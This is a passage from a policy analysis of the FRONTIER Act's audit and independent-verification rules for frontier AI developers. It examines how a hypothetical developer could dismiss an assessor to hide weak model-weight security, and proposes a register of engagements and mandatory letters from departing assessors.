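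The bill also forbids hiring an auditor if either side has a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest." Owning shares would surely count. The hope of future fees presumably would not, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. It is less clear whether the ban covers a security firm whose products run on the developer's models, or an evaluator that charges nothing but needs access to the developer's next model.

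The auditor must get timely access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs. But the developer may restrict it from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the premises. These restrictions are sensible precautions against theft, but because of them an auditor that loses the job halfway through could leave with almost no record of what it found.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact anything that would expose its trade secrets or cybersecurity, which could include most of the report's security findings. If it redacts anything, it must explain why in general terms and send the Under Secretary the unredacted version.

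Developers write their own audit summaries. The bill bans knowingly false statements in the reports developers publish about new models, but not in these summaries, although other laws against deception would still apply.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The largest developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to examine AI developers. This would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A compliance auditor would judge only whether the developer follows the framework, while an IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

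An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't read an unfavorable report and then keep it from the government. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its scope or access. Larkspur, the AI developer that found an assessor willing to leave out its research cluster, would have had more trouble hiding the omission, at least from the government.

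| | Financial audit of a US public company | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The audit committee | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays? | The company | The developer | Not stated, but presumably the developer |
| May pay depend on the result? | No | No | Not stated, but regulations could forbid it |
| Must anyone report a dismissal? | Yes, within four business days | No | No, but regulations could require it |
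| Is there rotation? | Partners only | No | No |
| Who gets the full report? | The public gets the full opinion | The developer, then the government | The developer and the government at once |

The bill would leave much of an IVO's independence to regulations. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write rules on conflicts of interest and on how IVOs disclose their funding. The Under Secretary could also write "any other rules reasonably necessary" to oversee IVOs, which probably includes a duty to report dismissals. This power applies only to IVOs, so it would be harder to use for compliance auditors.

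Licensing wouldn't make all IVOs equally strict. Each applicant proposes its own methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate and sets minimum requirements. IVOs also apply a broad test, under which a developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether a developer passes, and the developer could hire the one whose methods suited it.

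The threat of losing a license should discourage false passes. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turns out not to have been safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses, but it could also lead the IVO to protect itself by filling reports with minor recommendations, making the serious ones harder to find.

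Lawsuits would be much less of a deterrent. If a catastrophic risk from a model materialized, people could sue the licensed IVO that assessed the model only over deaths or serious injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and would lose if the IVO had followed the rules.

Suppose an IVO has four clients, each worth $2 million in future profit. If it refuses to pass one of them, it has a 50 percent chance of being dismissed by that client, an expected loss of $1 million. If it gives in, it has a 5 percent chance of the false pass being discovered and ending its business, an expected loss of $400,000, so it gains by giving in. A 5 percent chance of also paying $20 million in damages would raise the expected loss from giving in to $1.4 million, and the IVO would do better to refuse.

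The reason for the immunity is that a catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, and a small organization might be unable to insure itself against a lawsuit of that size. A cap on damages might have kept some of the deterrent while letting small IVOs enter the market. The immunity also does not seem to cover a customer's claim over an ordinary theft of weights, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

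Some of the bill's supporters want more competition among IVOs. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for what happens in the real world. That accountability matters because Newton and colleagues found shopping for internal control opinions mainly where auditors competed hardest. Under the bill, the GAO would report every year on how competitive the market is and what threatens IVOs' independence, but it would have trouble detecting shopping if nobody recorded dismissals.

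### Dismissing an assessor a month before its report

Suppose each of these rules applies to Larkspur. Its assessor is due to report at the end of June that eleven engineers can copy the model weights without approval. At the end of May, Larkspur dismisses the assessor, citing cost, and hires another.

If this were a compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act, Larkspur would never receive the first auditor's report, so the 30-day deadline for publishing it would never start. Larkspur could still meet its yearly deadline, because the July text sets a deadline for retaining an auditor but not for finishing the audit. The public would eventually see the second auditor's redacted report, which would have to list the people who did the work and describe their methods, but would not have to mention the first auditor.

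The second auditor might still find the problem. The auditor would have to check whether Larkspur followed its framework, which must cover all of Larkspur's frontier models and the security of their unpublished weights, so Larkspur would have a harder time excluding the research cluster than it did with a privately negotiated letter. But Larkspur writes the framework, within minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, and a vague promise to "limit access" would give the auditor a lot of discretion in judging whether Larkspur had kept it.

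The dismissed auditor would have few ways to warn the government. Any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights. But eleven engineers' ability to copy the weights is not an incident until someone misuses it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. A confidentiality agreement could also stop the auditor from telling anyone else.

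If the dismissed assessor was an IVO, the result would depend on whether it had already given Larkspur a favorable report. An IVO that learns something new and decides that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid has seven days to tell the Under Secretary. If it decided this in April, the government would know weeks before the dismissal, and Larkspur would gain little by dismissing it. The public would not see this warning, because the duty to publish covers only the regular reports. The rule also applies only once the IVO has decided, so an IVO that feared losing its contract could call its findings preliminary until June.

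An IVO in its first six months with Larkspur would have no earlier finding to correct, so this rule would not apply. The government might later notice Larkspur's payments in the IVO's funding disclosures, if the regulations required enough detail. But it might not find the draft, because the five-year record-keeping duty covers completed reports and the material behind them. Germer (2026) made a similar criticism of the bill in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

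| Rule | What the public would learn | What the government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The published results of the second audit | Probably little more, unless an employee spoke up |
| California register of auditors | Whether the second assessor was registered | Probably the same |
| EU code of practice | Probably very little | Why the developer chose the second evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The second auditor's redacted report | The second auditor's full report |
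| FRONTIER Act IVO, no earlier report | The second IVO's redacted report | Its full report, and perhaps that Larkspur had paid another IVO |
| FRONTIER Act IVO, favorable earlier report | Probably that the IVO had changed | The unfavorable finding, if the IVO had reached it before the dismissal |

Illinois does protect whistleblowers, but according to the official summary the protections are for "covered employees", so they would help a Larkspur engineer who objected to the dismissal more than they would help the assessor.

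The Under Secretary would have one strong power to deal with the case, which is to order a licensed IVO at any time to prepare and submit a report, for instance to validate earlier findings or follow up on a serious change in risk. That might include ordering the dismissed IVO to finish its work. But the Under Secretary would first have to learn of the dismissal.

### Telling the regulator

A register of engagements would fill that gap. At the start of each engagement, the developer would give the regulator the assessor's name and the scope of the work. If the engagement ended early, the developer would report that within a few days and state who ended it. Public companies must already file a similar report, on Form 8-K, when they change auditors. The register could stay confidential, since even an assessor's name might help a thief decide whom to attack.

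The duty to register could begin when the developer and the assessor sign a nondisclosure agreement. A careful developer would sign one before describing a weakness to an outsider, so the register would also list firms that Larkspur consulted but never hired. It would also include many innocent requests for quotes, which the regulator would need to avoid treating as failed audits.

Outsiders would benefit if the attestation letter had to include the register's count of how many assessors the developer had engaged for the period. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, outsiders should have 92 percent confidence in a clean letter if each developer makes one attempt, and 87 percent if each can make a second that nobody sees. If the register missed half of the failed first attempts, they should have 89 percent confidence in a clean letter that reported only one assessor. That would recover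 about half of the confidence lost to hidden second attempts.

The number alone would be unfair to a developer whose assessor had merged with a supplier. A letter from the former assessor would let the regulator tell that case from Larkspur's. The assessor would have to send it within two weeks of leaving, explain why the engagement ended, and attach any draft findings. Because only the regulator would read the letter, the assessor could describe the research cluster in full. The regulator could then tell Larkspur's customer that an earlier engagement had ended "with a disagreement" or "without one".

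Such a letter would remove much of the reason for dismissing an assessor late, since the government would get the finding anyway. The law would have to require one after every early departure, because an assessor that wrote one voluntarily might look disloyal to its other clients. It would also have to override confidentiality clauses in the contract and protect the letter from public records requests, as the FRONTIER Act already does for IVO reports.

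A developer could respond by ending the engagement before the assessor had written anything. The regulator would then get no draft, but it would still get a letter explaining why the assessor left. Auditors of British companies already write a similar explanation for shareholders.

### Contracts and control inside the developer

The standard contract that Brundage and colleagues want could make a late dismissal harder. To stop Larkspur, the contract would need to forbid dismissal between the draft and the final report except for misconduct or a lost license, and make the full fee payable in any case. It could also require both sides to record any change of scope and to keep a sealed copy of the assessor's notes at the developer's site, so that the notes survive a dismissal without leaving the building.

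Brundage and colleagues also proposed four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. If the assessor's letter stated the level, a customer would know roughly how thorough the audit was. A developer could then no longer pass off a short review as a thorough one, but the customer still could not tell from the level whether another assessor had come first.

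The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. If most good evaluators refused to work under weaker conditions, a developer would have trouble finding a respected one that would. But the standard is voluntary, and a developer looking for leniency can hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted it. A law could prevent this by accepting only assessments that meet the standard.

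The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions do not specify who inside the developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must examine whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework, and those staff may be the ones who hired the auditor. The bill could give the choice to independent directors and require them to meet the auditor alone before approving its dismissal. This would cost little, and the directors could read the full findings because they already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. But directors who answer only to shareholders might still approve the dismissal.

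### Assignment and the shortage of assessors

Having the government assign assessors would do the most to prevent shopping, but it would also be the largest change. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that a system including assignment can work. A smaller change would let developers choose their usual IVO but have the Under Secretary randomly assign a different one to repeat some of its work. The bill's power to order extra reports seems broad enough for this, though the bill doesn't specify who would pay.

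The extra work might be manageable. Suppose five developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes ten specialists two months. The ten assessments would keep about 17 people busy all year, and repeating two of them would take three or four more people. The total is a small share of the field's few hundred specialists, but perhaps few of them can judge the security of a data center.

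Cost is a weaker objection for developers of this size. Two repeat assessments at $500,000 each would cost $1 million a year, while a developer needs an IVO only if it has spent at least $10 billion over three years. The money may matter more to developers that only just qualify for the compliance audit. The hours their security staff spend answering questions could also delay repairs.

The regulator may be harder to set up than the market. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for saying too little about the office that would license IVOs. The July text lets the Under Secretary charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The same office would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, read at least two reports a year on each of the largest developers, and rule on disputes about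 redactions. If the office had no staff qualified to read a dismissed assessor's letter, the letter would do little good.

The methods may not be ready either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework relied on methods and deliverables that did not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, since its IVO requirement would start only a year after the first IVO with room for a client received its license. A register of engagements and a duty to report dismissals could start sooner, because an official can record that Larkspur dismissed its assessor in May without knowing how to measure a data center's security.
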